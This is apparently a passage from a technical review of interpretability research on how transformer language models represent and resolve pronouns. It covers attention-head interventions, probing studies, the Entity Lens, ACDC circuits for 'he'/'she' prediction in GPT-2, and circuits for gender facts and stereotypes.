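The encoder results are the closest evidence of what happens when a model reads a pronoun. When NLLB-200 translated into German, one encoder head attended from the English pronoun to its antecedent, but changing the strength of that attention had no real effect on accuracy. For French, at least four heads attended this way, and changing their attention had no real effect either. OPUS-MT also had one such head. Reducing its attention to the antecedent lowered accuracy, and increasing it raised accuracy only in the version that reads three earlier sentences, by 1.6 percentage points.

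Attention in the decoder mattered much more. Given one earlier sentence as context, OPUS-MT chose the right German pronoun 78.35% of the time. Forcing one head in the last decoder layer to attend to the antecedent raised this to 83.53%. Reducing the attention weight to 0.01 in the most responsive decoder head lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. In NLLB-200, forcing one decoder head to attend to the antecedent raised German accuracy by almost 3 points.

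The model seems to look up the antecedent when it has to choose the German pronoun and to make little use of the link in the English text. This doesn't establish lazy resolution, because the right pronoun depends on the gender of a German noun that the encoder never receives. Looking up that noun would help the decoder even if the encoder had already resolved "it". The researchers also changed the heads one at a time, so another head may have made up for the loss.

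The study shows that where a head attends is separate from what it copies. Some heads attended little to the antecedent, but forcing them to attend to it improved accuracy, by 3 points for one head in NLLB-200. Their value and output matrices could copy useful information from the antecedent, but their queries and keys didn't select it. Mąka and colleagues also trained only the query and key matrices of the OPUS-MT head in the last decoder layer. This raised accuracy from 78.35% to 82.08% without changing the head's value and output matrices.

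### Redirecting heads in GPT-2

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) reports a similar test on GPT-2 small, with verbs instead of pronouns. Earlier work had identified four heads that attend from a verb to its subject. After "The woman by the window is", the word "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. The researchers forced all four heads to attend only to "window" when processing "is".

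They scored the model's preference from 0 to 1, where 1 means it predicts as if the woman were the only noun in the sentence and 0 means it predicts as if the window were the only noun. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. They also compared the four heads with random sets of four others. On the measure based on word pairs, the random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of resampled comparisons, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a measure that used all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just under the 5% threshold.

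Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. Either could also be true of a coreference head. But their test covers one small model and 48 sentences, and pronouns may depend more on a few heads than verbs do.

Removing attention heads can greatly reduce accuracy when researchers choose the heads by their effect on the output rather than by their attention. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* identifies heads by patching their outputs, and removing 11 of them reduced accuracy to 0.16 in both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. But those heads help a model choose a pronoun, so this result doesn't show what the model stores when it reads one.

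### Tracing a prediction back to earlier words

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, avoided attention weights altogether. They worked with OPT, an open decoder-only model from Meta, in a version with about 125 million parameters. Their method splits the model's scores for the next token, $z$, into one part for each earlier token and a remainder:

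$$z = \sum_k z'_k + b$$

The part $z'_k$ follows token $k$ through every layer, including any information that reached the last position by way of other words. To measure how much token $k$ helped to predict the next word $w$, the researchers subtract its part and compare the probabilities:

$$\Delta_k = \log_2 p(w) - \log_2 p_{\text{without } k}(w)$$

If removing "Anna" cut the probability of the next word from 0.4 to 0.1, "Anna" would score 2. These scores correlated only weakly with attention weights, and the correlation was weaker in the higher layers than in the first layer.

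Oh and Schuler applied this to CoNLL-2012, which Clark and colleagues had also used. For each expression with an antecedent, they checked whether the word that contributed most to predicting it belonged to one of its antecedents. The baseline picks the most recent word of the same part of speech, which for a pronoun means the most recent pronoun. The last column shows how often an expression's main word repeats that of an earlier coreferent expression. All figures are percentages.

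| Expression | Baseline | Top contributor is an antecedent | Repeated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular proper noun | 23.19 | 61.21 | 68.80 |
| Singular common noun | 12.55 | 43.39 | 48.75 |
| Personal pronoun | 36.80 | 26.55 | 30.92 |
| Possessive pronoun | 36.45 | 23.29 | 30.59 |

For names, the antecedent was often the top contributor because the name's earlier occurrence made it more likely to appear again. A model can repeat "Anna" without working out that both mentions refer to the same woman. For pronouns, the top contributor was more often the most recent pronoun than an antecedent.

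This result doesn't count against the eager account, because the method measures how OPT predicts "she", before "she" is in the text. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't measure a word's influence on where the heads attend. The result is still a reason for caution about studies of coreference heads, since apparent coreference links may come from repeated words.

### What an attention pattern can establish

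A head that picked out the antecedent in well-controlled sentences would still be informative. Suppose its attention at "herself" switched from one name to the other when Anna and Maria were swapped, and went to Maria in "Maria, who admires Anna, had blamed herself". The query at "herself" would then match the right key each time, so the model would have enough information at the pronoun to locate the antecedent. That would contradict a strict version of the lazy account, in which the model doesn't search for the antecedent until a later word needs it.

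But later positions have no access to the head's attention weights, so the result of that search is available to them only if the head adds something different to the vector at "herself" for each woman. A researcher can check this by computing the head's output in both sentences, and then use a probe to test whether the difference remains after the later layers.

A model without a coreference head could still resolve pronouns eagerly. Several heads could each copy part of the information, or one head could get it from another word, such as "blamed". Attention patterns are therefore most useful for choosing which heads to test.

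## What can be decoded from a pronoun's representation

Researchers have studied what a pronoun's vector contains by training probes on it or comparing it with the vectors of other words.

Most of the probes received two vectors, one from the pronoun and one from a candidate antecedent, and had to predict whether the pronoun refers to that candidate. This is easier than identifying the antecedent from the pronoun's vector alone. If the vectors at "she" and "Anna" both contain little more than "feminine, singular, person", a probe that receives both can match them, even though nothing at "she" distinguishes Anna from any other woman. A model that works out the referent only when a later prediction needs it would also pass the test, since its vectors must contain whatever it needs to find the antecedent later.

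### Early probes of GPT and BERT

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, probed BERT, the first GPT and two older systems. GPT is the most relevant here because it was a 12-layer transformer that processed text only from left to right. The probe received only the vectors of two expressions in a sentence and classified whether both refer to the same thing. Some test sentences were like "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where grammar allows "they" to mean either group.

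To measure how well the probe performed without context, Tenney and colleagues also trained it on plain word embeddings. Across eight tasks, including coreference, the models' vectors captured syntax well but improved only a little on the embeddings in tasks that depend on meaning. For GPT and BERT, a weighted mix of all the layers worked better than the embeddings and top layer alone, by 1 to 3 points on average. They concluded that the most relevant information is in the middle layers.

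*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) gives layer-by-layer scores for the same GPT model. A probe for coreference links scored 72.6 on the embeddings, 76.1 after layer 5 (the best layer) and 70.4 after layer 12 (the last). The gain from the embeddings to the best layer was only 3.5 points, compared with 9.6 points for semantic links between words. The coreference score isn't specific to pronouns, so the gain for pronouns alone could be larger.

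### Separating grammar from reference

Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, expected language models to learn that a pronoun agrees with its antecedent in gender and number, but not that the two refer to the same entity. They tested an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) with 126 million parameters and Transformer-XL with 151 million. Both models read from left to right and learned from the same Wikipedia articles.

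The test texts came from OntoNotes, a collection in which annotators had marked coreference. For each pronoun with an antecedent among the previous 60 tokens, the probe had to pick out an antecedent from those tokens. If $h_t$ is the last-layer vector at the pronoun and $h_i$ the one at an earlier token, the probe computes

$$o_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_i + b), \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(o_i \cdot o_t)}{\sum_m \exp(o_m \cdot o_t)}$$

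and picks the token with the highest $p_i$. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $o_t$ is the pronoun's own vector after the same treatment.) The researchers trained $W$ and $b$ on 4,949 pronouns and tested the probe on 45,665. They kept the training set small partly to make it harder for the probe to learn the task by itself.

The formula is similar to how an attention head scores a query against its keys. A high score would show that a head could find the antecedent from these vectors, but not that the pronoun's vector contains the antecedent's identity.

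| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Earlier token with the most similar vector, Transformer-XL | 48.5 |
| Nearest earlier mention of any entity | 56.1 |
| Nearest token identical to the pronoun | 61.3 |
| Probe on the LSTM | 64.8 |
| Probe on Transformer-XL | 75.9 |

Any expression for the same entity counted as correct, including an earlier "she", so choosing the nearest identical pronoun was correct 61.3% of the time. The probe on Transformer-XL scored 14.6 percentage points higher.

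The probe's choices show that it relied heavily on grammar. When it linked a singular pronoun to a noun, the noun was singular almost 99% of the time. It mostly linked "he" to "he", "his" and "him". In a passage about Peter and the high priest's servant girl, it linked "him" to the priest, who matches the pronoun grammatically, as Peter does.

Sorodoc and colleagues tested whether the vectors contain more than grammar by looking at passages where agreement doesn't settle what the pronoun refers to. In about 10% of the test cases, another entity in the window went by the same pronoun, as when a text calls two men "he". The probe on Transformer-XL was right in 49.1% of these cases, while picking one of the pronouns in the window at random would be right 20.3% of the time. The vectors therefore help to tell such entities apart, though a preference for the most recent "he" would probably also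 beat a random choice, and the probe did tend to favor recent words.

A second probe dealt with this problem better. It took the vectors of two pronouns from the same document and predicted whether the pronouns referred to the same entity. A trained linear map turned each vector into 400 numbers, and the cosine between the two results measured their similarity. The researchers then compared only pairs of identical pronouns, such as "she" and "she", that were similar distances apart. The two pronouns in a pair were consistently more similar when they referred to the same entity than when they didn't, and the difference was larger in Transformer-XL than in the LSTM.

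Gender and number can't explain that result, because they are the same in both kinds of pair. But distance also strongly affected the vectors. On average, two nearby pronouns for different entities had more similar vectors than two distant pronouns for the same entity. When the researchers tried to tell entities apart across a whole document, regardless of distance, they were unable to.

It is also unclear whether the similarity reflects identity. Sorodoc and colleagues suggest that models pick up information about entities because a text tends to mention the same entity in similar contexts. If a story has a surgeon and a pilot, two "she"s that refer to the surgeon might have similar vectors because both sentences are about operations, even if neither vector records which woman "she" is.

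### Which noun does the pronoun's vector resemble?

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) asked whether BERT's vector for a pronoun reflects its antecedent more than the other noun in the sentence. They used sentences in which grammar identifies the antecedent. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", "himself" refers to the politician. If "him" replaces "himself", it can't refer to the politician, and the researchers take it to mean the person.

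Their method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. It compares two sets of vectors by checking whether the same items are close together in both. For example, take these three sentences:

1. "The cook believes that the doctor loves himself"
2. "The pilot believes that the nurse loves himself"
3. "The baker believes that the lawyer loves himself"

If the vectors at "himself" reflect the antecedent, sentences 1 and 2 should have the closest vectors, because "doctor" and "nurse" are similar words. If they reflect the other noun, sentences 1 and 3 should have the closest, because "cook" and "baker" are similar. The table gives invented distances between the sentences, with higher numbers meaning less similar.

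| Sentences | Antecedents | Other nouns | BERT's vectors at "himself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The researcher then compares the columns by rank. The three pairs are in the same order in the last column as in the antecedent column, so the rank correlation between those columns is 1. The last column's rank correlation with the column for the other nouns is −0.5. In this example, the vectors at "himself" reflect the antecedent.

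The real study used the last layer of BERT, with 1,828 sentences ending in a reflexive and 1,826 ending in an ordinary pronoun. To represent the nouns, Lepori and McCoy used GloVe, an older set of word vectors that stay the same in every sentence. They joined the GloVe vector of the pronoun to that of the antecedent, the other noun, or a random noun that wasn't in the sentence. They drew 200 sentences at a time, 100 times over. These are the resulting correlations with BERT's vectors:

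| Pronoun | Antecedent | Other noun | Noun not in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive ("himself") | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary ("him") | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

All the differences within a row are statistically significant. The high values in the last column are expected because every version includes the pronoun's own GloVe vector, so only the differences are informative.

The two sentence types control for word position, because replacing "himself" with "him" moves the antecedent from the second noun to the first and changes nothing else. If BERT's vectors simply reflected the nearest noun, they would reflect the politician in both cases. A pointer to the antecedent's position can't explain the result either. The antecedent is the second noun in every reflexive sentence, so the pointer would be the same in all of them and couldn't make some of the vectors more alike than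 others. The vectors must therefore reflect something about the noun itself.

This is good evidence that BERT copies some of the antecedent's content to the pronoun. But the antecedent scored only slightly higher than the other noun, by 0.021 for reflexives and 0.011 for ordinary pronouns. The other noun also scored higher than a noun that wasn't in the sentence, so the pronouns' vectors contain traces of both candidates.

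The result may not carry over to decoder-only models, because BERT attends in both directions. No word follows the pronoun to help resolve it, but "politician" can attend to "himself", so BERT can mark that noun as the antecedent in one layer and copy the result to "himself" in a later one. In a decoder-only model, the vector at "politician" is the same whether the sentence ends in "himself" or "him".

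Lepori and McCoy also tried an ordinary probe, which used BERT's vector for the pronoun and the GloVe vector of another word in the sentence to predict whether that word was the antecedent. It did no better than always predicting "no". However, the probe was a logistic regression, which adds one score for the pronoun to one for the other word, so it could not check whether the two match. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about BERT.

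### Implicit causality in GPT-2 XL

Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, made a similar comparison in models that read only from left to right. They used sentences in which the verb suggests who the pronoun refers to, a property of verbs that linguists call implicit causality. In "Sally frightened Mary because she was so terrifying", most English speakers take "she" to be Sally, but if "feared" replaces "frightened", they take it to be Mary.

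The researchers first tested which pronoun the models predict, rather than how they interpret one, using prompts about a man and a woman, such as "the man accused the woman because". GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers, behaved much as people do. It gave "he" a higher probability when the verb pointed to the man, and "she" when it pointed to the woman, whether that person was the subject or the object. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2022) reproduced earlier results on pronoun prediction.

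In one test, Davis and van Schijndel used 6,888 sentences with 246 verbs. Both people in each sentence had the same gender, as in "The mother amused the girl because she". In each layer, they correlated the vector at the pronoun with the vectors at the two nouns, here "mother" and "girl". In GPT-2 XL, from layer 15 to layer 47, the pronoun's vector was slightly more similar to the subject's when the verb favored the subject as the referent. They found no such effect for the object. Transformer-XL showed a small effect for the object in layers 12 to 18 and none for the subject. The LSTMs showed neither effect.

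The subject effect is easier to interpret than the object effect because of causal masking. "Mother" comes before the verb, so its vector is the same in "The mother amused the girl" and "The mother applauded the girl". Any change in similarity must come from the vector at "she". "Girl" comes after the verb, so its vector can differ between the two sentences, and a change in similarity could come from either "girl" or "she".

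Even so, the vector at "she" may have become more similar to the one at "mother" without encoding the mother's identity. The vector at "mother" may also encode that she is the subject of the sentence, and the vector at "she" could share only that information, as a pointer such as "the subject of the last clause". One way to check would be to compare "she" with the subjects of other sentences, such as "queen". If "she" resembled those subjects just as much, the similarity would not be specific to the mother.

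However, comparing raw vectors may miss a lot. In the study by Sorodoc and colleagues, the most similar raw vector in Transformer-XL belonged to an antecedent only 48.5% of the time, while a trained probe on the same vectors reached 75.9%. A trained probe could therefore find a larger difference where raw similarity differs only slightly.

Davis and van Schijndel also tested the relative pronoun "who", in phrases like "the man admired the agent of the rockers who". People are more likely to take "who" to mean the agent after a verb like "admired" than after a neutral one like "worked with". In GPT-2 XL, the vector at "who" was likewise more similar to "agent" after verbs like "admired". But the type of verb had no significant effect on whether the model predicted "was" or "were" next. Both models almost certainly had access to the relevant information at "who" without it affecting their prediction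 of the next word.

### Reconstructing a name from a single vector

A more demanding test is whether a model can write out a name from one vector, without being given a candidate name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) tested this for names in news texts, using decoder-only models from the Pythia and Microsoft Phi families with up to about 7 billion parameters.

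Most of these names take up several tokens. "Mandelbrot", for example, becomes "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". The researchers run the model on a sentence and save the vector at the last token of the name, here "t", after some layer. They then start a new run and insert the saved vector where the model would normally receive a word embedding. Next to it they insert a task vector, which acts as an instruction to write out the name. They train one task vector for each layer and leave the model unchanged. An output counts as correct only if it reproduces the name exactly.

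In a second version, the model also receives the original text and can copy the name from it. As a control, the researchers repeated both versions with random sequences of three tokens, training new task vectors for them.

| What the model has to write out | From the vector alone | With the text available |
|---|---|---|
| Names | up to 65% | 93% |
| Random sequences of three tokens | 9% | 19% |

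The 93% and the control figures are for Phi-2, a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Phi-2 could write out 33% of the names from the embedding of the last token alone, partly because some names are only one token long. The layers raised this to 64%, so after reading a name, Phi-2 has often gathered information from the earlier tokens at the last one. The 9% for random sequences shows that it does this much less for arbitrary adjacent words.

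This is a bit like eager resolution on a small scale, since the model combines the parts of a name as soon as it has read them. But it doesn't store every name in full. The model could write out many more names with the text available than from the vector alone, so the vector often has enough information to find the name in the text but not to spell it. Names that are common in a large collection of training texts were easier to reconstruct from the vector alone, and frequency mattered more than length.

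Morand and colleagues started with a random vector and adjusted it until the model produced a given name from it. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length, so limited capacity doesn't explain the missing names. They conclude that a model doesn't need to store a rare name in full when it can copy it from the text. A model could likewise store just enough information at "herself" to find "Anna" again.

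The 65% figure also understates how often the vector identifies the entity. In one case that counted as a failure, the model wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon", the same city's newer name. Other failures were real confusions, such as "Peter Huber" for "Guenther Huber".

### The Entity Lens and "the latter"

Once the task vectors are trained, researchers can apply them to any token, a method Morand and colleagues call the Entity Lens. The lens can reveal an entity that the text only describes. In Phi-2, given "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produces "Paris" for "City of Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" for "landmark". But "Eiffel Tower" would also be a natural continuation of the phrase, so at "landmark" the lens may be decoding the model's prediction of the next words.

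Morand and colleagues applied the lens to "the latter" in "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells". The lens gives "Mandelbrot" at "latter", which they take to show that the model associates the expression with the right person. This is their closest case to a personal pronoun, since they didn't apply the lens to one in either of their example sentences.

This is weak evidence, because they used the version of the lens that has the text available. Even when it starts from a word's embedding, which contains nothing about this sentence, the lens gives "Mandelbrot" at "latter", "meet", the comma and "the". So "Mandelbrot" seems to be a default answer for this sentence. The layer 11 results are more suggestive, because the lens gives "Gaston Julia" at "the" and "tells" but "Mandelbrot" at "latter". However, this is only one sentence, and the model could have worked out what "the latter"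 refers to from the text during decoding.

The version without the text would be a much better test of pronouns. Researchers could apply it to "herself" in "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself" and in the same sentence with the names swapped. The lens would have no names to copy, so if it gave "Anna" for the first and "Maria" for the second, the vector must contain something specific to each woman. If it gave neither name, the vector could still contain the woman's identity in a form that task vectors trained on names can't decode.

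### What goes beyond gender and number

Gender and number alone can't explain two of these results, both from left-to-right models. Sorodoc and colleagues found that identical pronouns have more similar vectors when they refer to the same entity, and Davis and van Schijndel found that the vector for "she" is slightly more similar to that of a subject the verb favors. Both effects fit the eager account, but they would also appear if the vectors recorded the topic of a sentence or a grammatical role. The clearest evidence that a pronoun's vector reflects its specific antecedent comes from BERT, but the antecedent's advantage over the wrong noun was small.

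The transformers in those three studies date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may well store more in a pronoun's representation. Recent work has mostly used other methods. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the probability a model assigns to a referring expression and how well it answers questions about the text. Neither measure shows where in the text the model works out what the expression refers to. Dang and colleagues describe their attention head in Qwen3-1.7B as a representation of coreference, but they base this on where the head attends.

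*Slot Machines* did use probes, on Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. Its texts describe eight characters, each introduced by name and then called "they", as in "George: They find themselves drawn to the spaces between raindrops". Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as "patient". At the full stops, after layer 45 of 64, a probe could identify the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. This doesn't show that the model resolves "they", because the description itself reveals the trait, and the probe identified traits rather than people.

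But the study did show that a model may not use information that a probe can easily decode. When the question was "What is the tall entity's name?", the model didn't use the information about the tall character that it had stored at the next character's tokens, even though a linear probe could read the answer there. It took the answer from the tall character's own tokens instead. It did use the stored information for other questions, such as who came after Alice in the story. Similarly, a model could store Anna's identity at "herself" and use it to predict some later words, but still take the answer from "Anna" when asked who got the blame.

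## How GPT-2 chooses between "he" and "she"

Choosing a pronoun is easier to study than interpreting one, because the choice is the next word the model predicts. After "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the next word should be "he", and with Sarah in place of Dave it should be "she". Researchers can use these prompts to find where the model keeps information about a person between the name and the word that depends on it. In GPT-2 small, one such place is the word "is". Because the prompts don't contain a pronoun, they can't be used to study what a model writes into a pronoun's vector.

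### From the name to "is" to the pronoun

*Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* describes how Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer traced this choice at a hackathon in 2023 using ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) explains the algorithm and repeats the analysis.

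ACDC treats the model as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and each connection carries the output of one component to a later one. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a baseline prompt, here "That person is a really great friend, isn't", which gives no clue to the person's gender. It then deletes the connection for good if

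$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without this connection. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predictions of the reduced graph are from those of the full model, averaged over the prompts. Conmy and colleagues used 100 prompts and set $\tau$ to 0.05. If cutting a connection raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.22, the algorithm would delete it, but if the divergence rose to 0.31, the connection would stay.

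The researchers also gave the most important words their own nodes, so the circuit shows at which word each step happens. In "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", these were "Sarah", "is", "person" and the two tokens in "isn't" ("isn" and "'t"). In the table, head 4.3 is head 3 of layer 4, counting both from zero.

| Word | Components | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| "Sarah" | Head 0.4 and MLPs 0, 3 and 5 | Process the name; head 0.4 attends to the name itself |
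| "is" | Heads 4.3 and 6.0 | Attend to the name and copy information from it |
| "is" | MLP 7 | Processes what the heads have copied |
| "'t" | Heads 9.7 and 10.9 | Attend to "is" and copy information from it |
| "'t" | MLPs 10 and 11 | Have the largest direct effect on the predicted word |

MLP 7 at "is" has more incoming connections than any other node in the circuit. Attention heads can read its output from layer 8 onwards, so the heads in layers 9 and 10 can copy it to the last position.

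The MLPs contribute more here than in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to repeat the correct one of two names. That may be because the model can copy a name directly, but to choose a pronoun it has to turn "Sarah" into "female" and then into "she".

Mathwin and Corlouer also checked the route without ACDC. In ordinary runs of the model, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attended to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attended to "is". They then used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, and found further evidence that the route through "is" matters.

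### How well the circuit explains the choice

One of the circuits in the original report reached about 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of the model's pairs of heads and positions. This is less selective than it sounds, because many of the pairs are easy to rule out. A judge pointed out in the comments on the hackathon entry that most words in the prompt probably don't matter for the pronoun, and leaving them out removes a large share of the pairs.

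Mathwin and Corlouer also found a circuit that did better at the task than the full model. The full model must contain components that make the right pronoun less likely, and this circuit leaves them out, so it isn't an accurate copy of the model.

The replication by Conmy and colleagues adds less evidence than a replication normally would, because it used the same algorithm and prompts and the same kind of baseline. Any problem with those would affect both results.

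The baseline is the most serious problem. "Dave" differs from "That person" not only in gender but also in being a name, so parts of the circuit could detect that the sentence is about a named person and that a pronoun should come next, whatever the gender. The same judge would have compared each name with one of the opposite gender, which would cancel out everything the two names have in common.

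This matters most for a connection that the judge found surprising. In the original circuit, information from the name affects the keys at "is", which determine how strongly the last position attends to that word. The keys might change only because "is" follows a name. But for the model to choose between "he" and "she" by this route, the values that the heads copy from "is" have to carry the gender.

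ACDC can also miss a route when the model has two that produce the same output. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the other still produced the output, and then kept the second. If GPT-2 can get Sarah's gender both from "is" and directly from "Sarah", ACDC could drop one of these routes even though the model normally uses both. So the circuit is better evidence that the route through "is" exists than that it is the only one.

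### Gender, stored at a verb

GPT-2 copies some information from the name to "is", several words before it predicts the pronoun at "'t". A model that left all the work until the prediction would instead look up the name from "'t". Conmy and colleagues call this copying early evidence for the "summarization motif", in which a model collects information at an intermediate word and later reads it from there.

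The next word after "is" in these prompts is "a", and the person's gender hardly helps predict that. So the copying looks like pre-caching, which means storing information because a later prediction will need it. But it could also be circuit sharing. A subject's gender does help at "is" in some sentences, such as "Sarah is pregnant", and the model may run the same computation even where it doesn't help.

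There is also a grammatical reason to store the information at the verb. A tag question such as "isn't she" repeats the verb of the main clause and takes its pronoun from that verb's subject. To complete "isn't", the model can find the earlier "is" and read the subject's gender there. The judge also suspected some kind of grammatical circuit. If this explanation is right, GPT-2 may use "is" less to predict pronouns in other kinds of sentences.

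This makes eager resolution only somewhat more plausible. It shows that even a small model copies information about a person to a later word before it needs that information. However, that word is a verb, and the information is probably no more than the person's gender. "Sarah" and "Emily" both lead to "she", so the model could complete every prompt correctly even if its vector at "is" didn't distinguish one woman from another. To test whether that vector holds more than gender, one could patch it from a sentence about Emily into one about Sarah and then ask the model for the name.

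Such copying complicates studies of how models interpret pronouns. A probe could find the subject's gender at many words besides the pronoun, and the gender could still reach the pronoun through the verb during an attention knockout.

### When a text gives the gender several times

Each of these prompts has one cue to the person's gender, but ordinary texts usually have several. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) tested which cues GPT-2 and BERT use. They used Wikipedia biographies with two to six cues, such as names, pronouns and words like "actress". For example, a text might read "Anna Smith is an actress. She lives in Rome with", where the next word is "her" and the cues are "Anna", "Smith", "actress" and "She".

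The task was to predict the last pronoun in each text. GPT-2's input included only the words before the pronoun, while BERT's also included the words after it, with a mask in place of the pronoun. GPT-2 was right 66.7% of the time and BERT 86.6%. Further training on this task raised these figures to 77.9% and 97.8%. The researchers analysed the models before and after this training, using only the texts on which the model chose the right pronoun.

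Their first method, Value Zeroing, measures how much each word contributes to the vector from which the model predicts the pronoun. In each layer, they set one word's value vector to zero, so that the heads could still attend to that word but copied nothing from it. If $x$ is the original vector at the prediction position and $x^{(i)}$ is the vector with word $i$ zeroed, the word's score is the cosine distance between them:

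$$s_i = 1 - \cos\left(x, x^{(i)}\right)$$

They then scaled each text's scores to add up to 1. GPT-2 drew mostly on the later cues and least on the first, and the difference was greatest near the last layers. BERT instead drew mostly on the first one or two cues. Raw attention weights showed no clear pattern, which is another reason not to judge a word's importance by its attention weight.

The second method tests whether the contribution affects the choice. The researchers made a second version of each text with the gender of every cue reversed, so that "actress" became "actor" and "She" became "He". They then ran the model on the original text, replaced one word's value vector in one layer with the corresponding vector from the reversed text, and measured how much the probability of the right pronoun fell. They left the attention weights in that layer unchanged.

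The results mostly agreed with those of Value Zeroing. BERT's choice depended most on the first cue, and GPT-2's on the later ones. The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, where the first mattered more. Those cues were the person's first and last names, and a last name usually gives no information about gender.

Since the first cue was usually a name and the later ones often were not, the researchers repeated the Value Zeroing test with "he" or "she" in place of the name. The pattern stayed the same in both models, so it depends on the order of the cues rather than on which one is a name.

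For GPT-2, the last cue before a pronoun is often another pronoun. If the model predicts "her" from the "She" before it, it can use the gender of the word "She" without linking it to Anna Smith. This fits Oh and Schuler's results for pronouns in OPT. The shortcut rarely causes mistakes in a biography, because nearly all the cues refer to the same person, but it could easily cause them in a text about two people.

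But the last cue may also matter because it has collected information from the earlier ones. The reversed text changes the gender of every cue. In GPT-2, the vector at "She" can include information copied from "Anna" and "actress", so in a deep layer its value vector from the reversed text may undo all three cues at once. The vector at "Anna" can't include anything from later words. Amirzadeh and colleagues didn't separate the gender that "She" carries by itself from any gender it received from earlier words, which is the distinction that matters for eager resolution.

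Their comparison could also overlook a word like "is". They scored each cue separately but averaged the scores of all the other words. If GPT-2 stored the gender at one verb in a long biography, that verb's high score would barely raise the average.

### Facts and stereotypes in the same circuit

Researchers have often looked for these circuits to remove gender bias. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, searched GPT-2 small with three methods: ACDC, the causal mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had used, and their own DiffMask+, which needs less computation and learns which components it can mask. The three methods identified many of the same components, but the results depended on the dataset, so a circuit found with one type of sentence may not be the model's general circuit for gender.

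In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) examined this in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. They varied the source of the gender and the prediction that depends on it. "Mary is nice, isn't" and "The sister is nice, isn't" have a factual answer, whereas in "The nurse is nice, isn't" only a stereotype favours "she". In other prompts, such as "Mary identifies as", the model has to predict the gender itself.

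For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They used EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, to estimate the effect of every connection without testing them one at a time. The table compares Llama's circuit for prompts like "Mary is nice, isn't" with four others. Each figure is the number of components or connections that two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them.

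| Compared with prompts like | Shared components | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|
| "The woman is nice, isn't" | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| "The sister is nice, isn't" | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| "The nurse is nice, isn't" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "Mary identifies as" | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The circuits for facts and stereotypes overlap a great deal, and each could perform much of the other's task. When Veloso and Schütze removed the neurons that mattered most for stereotyped predictions, the models also became much worse at predicting factual gender. So these components seem to carry an association with "she" or "he", whether it comes from a woman's name or from an occupation. The model could do this without keeping track of a particular person.

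These results make GPT-2's circuit look less general. Mathwin and Corlouer used only names, and in the newer models, the circuits for names recovered the least of the models' behaviour on other types of prompt. Even with the same name, asking for a gender instead of a pronoun changed most of the connections. The path through heads 4.3 and 6.0 is probably GPT-2's way of completing one kind of sentence about a named person.

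*GKnow* doesn't show whether Llama also stores the gender at "is", even though some of its prompts are almost the same as the ones for GPT-2. Its circuits show which components pass information to each other, but not at which word.

### Why most circuits leave out the position

Most automatic methods give each connection a single score for the whole text. Suppose one model resolves "herself" eagerly, with a head that copies "Anna" into the vector at that word. Another model resolves it lazily, with the same head copying "Anna" into the vector at "was", where it is used for the prediction. If a method merges the positions, the head appears once in each circuit, and the two circuits may look identical.

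Conmy and colleagues ran into this problem with a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. Earlier manual work had found that head 4 of layer 1 does two different jobs at two positions. ACDC found the head but couldn't separate the jobs, because the researchers had merged the positions to save computing time. The pronoun circuit shows something about "is" only because they kept the main positions separate in that experiment.

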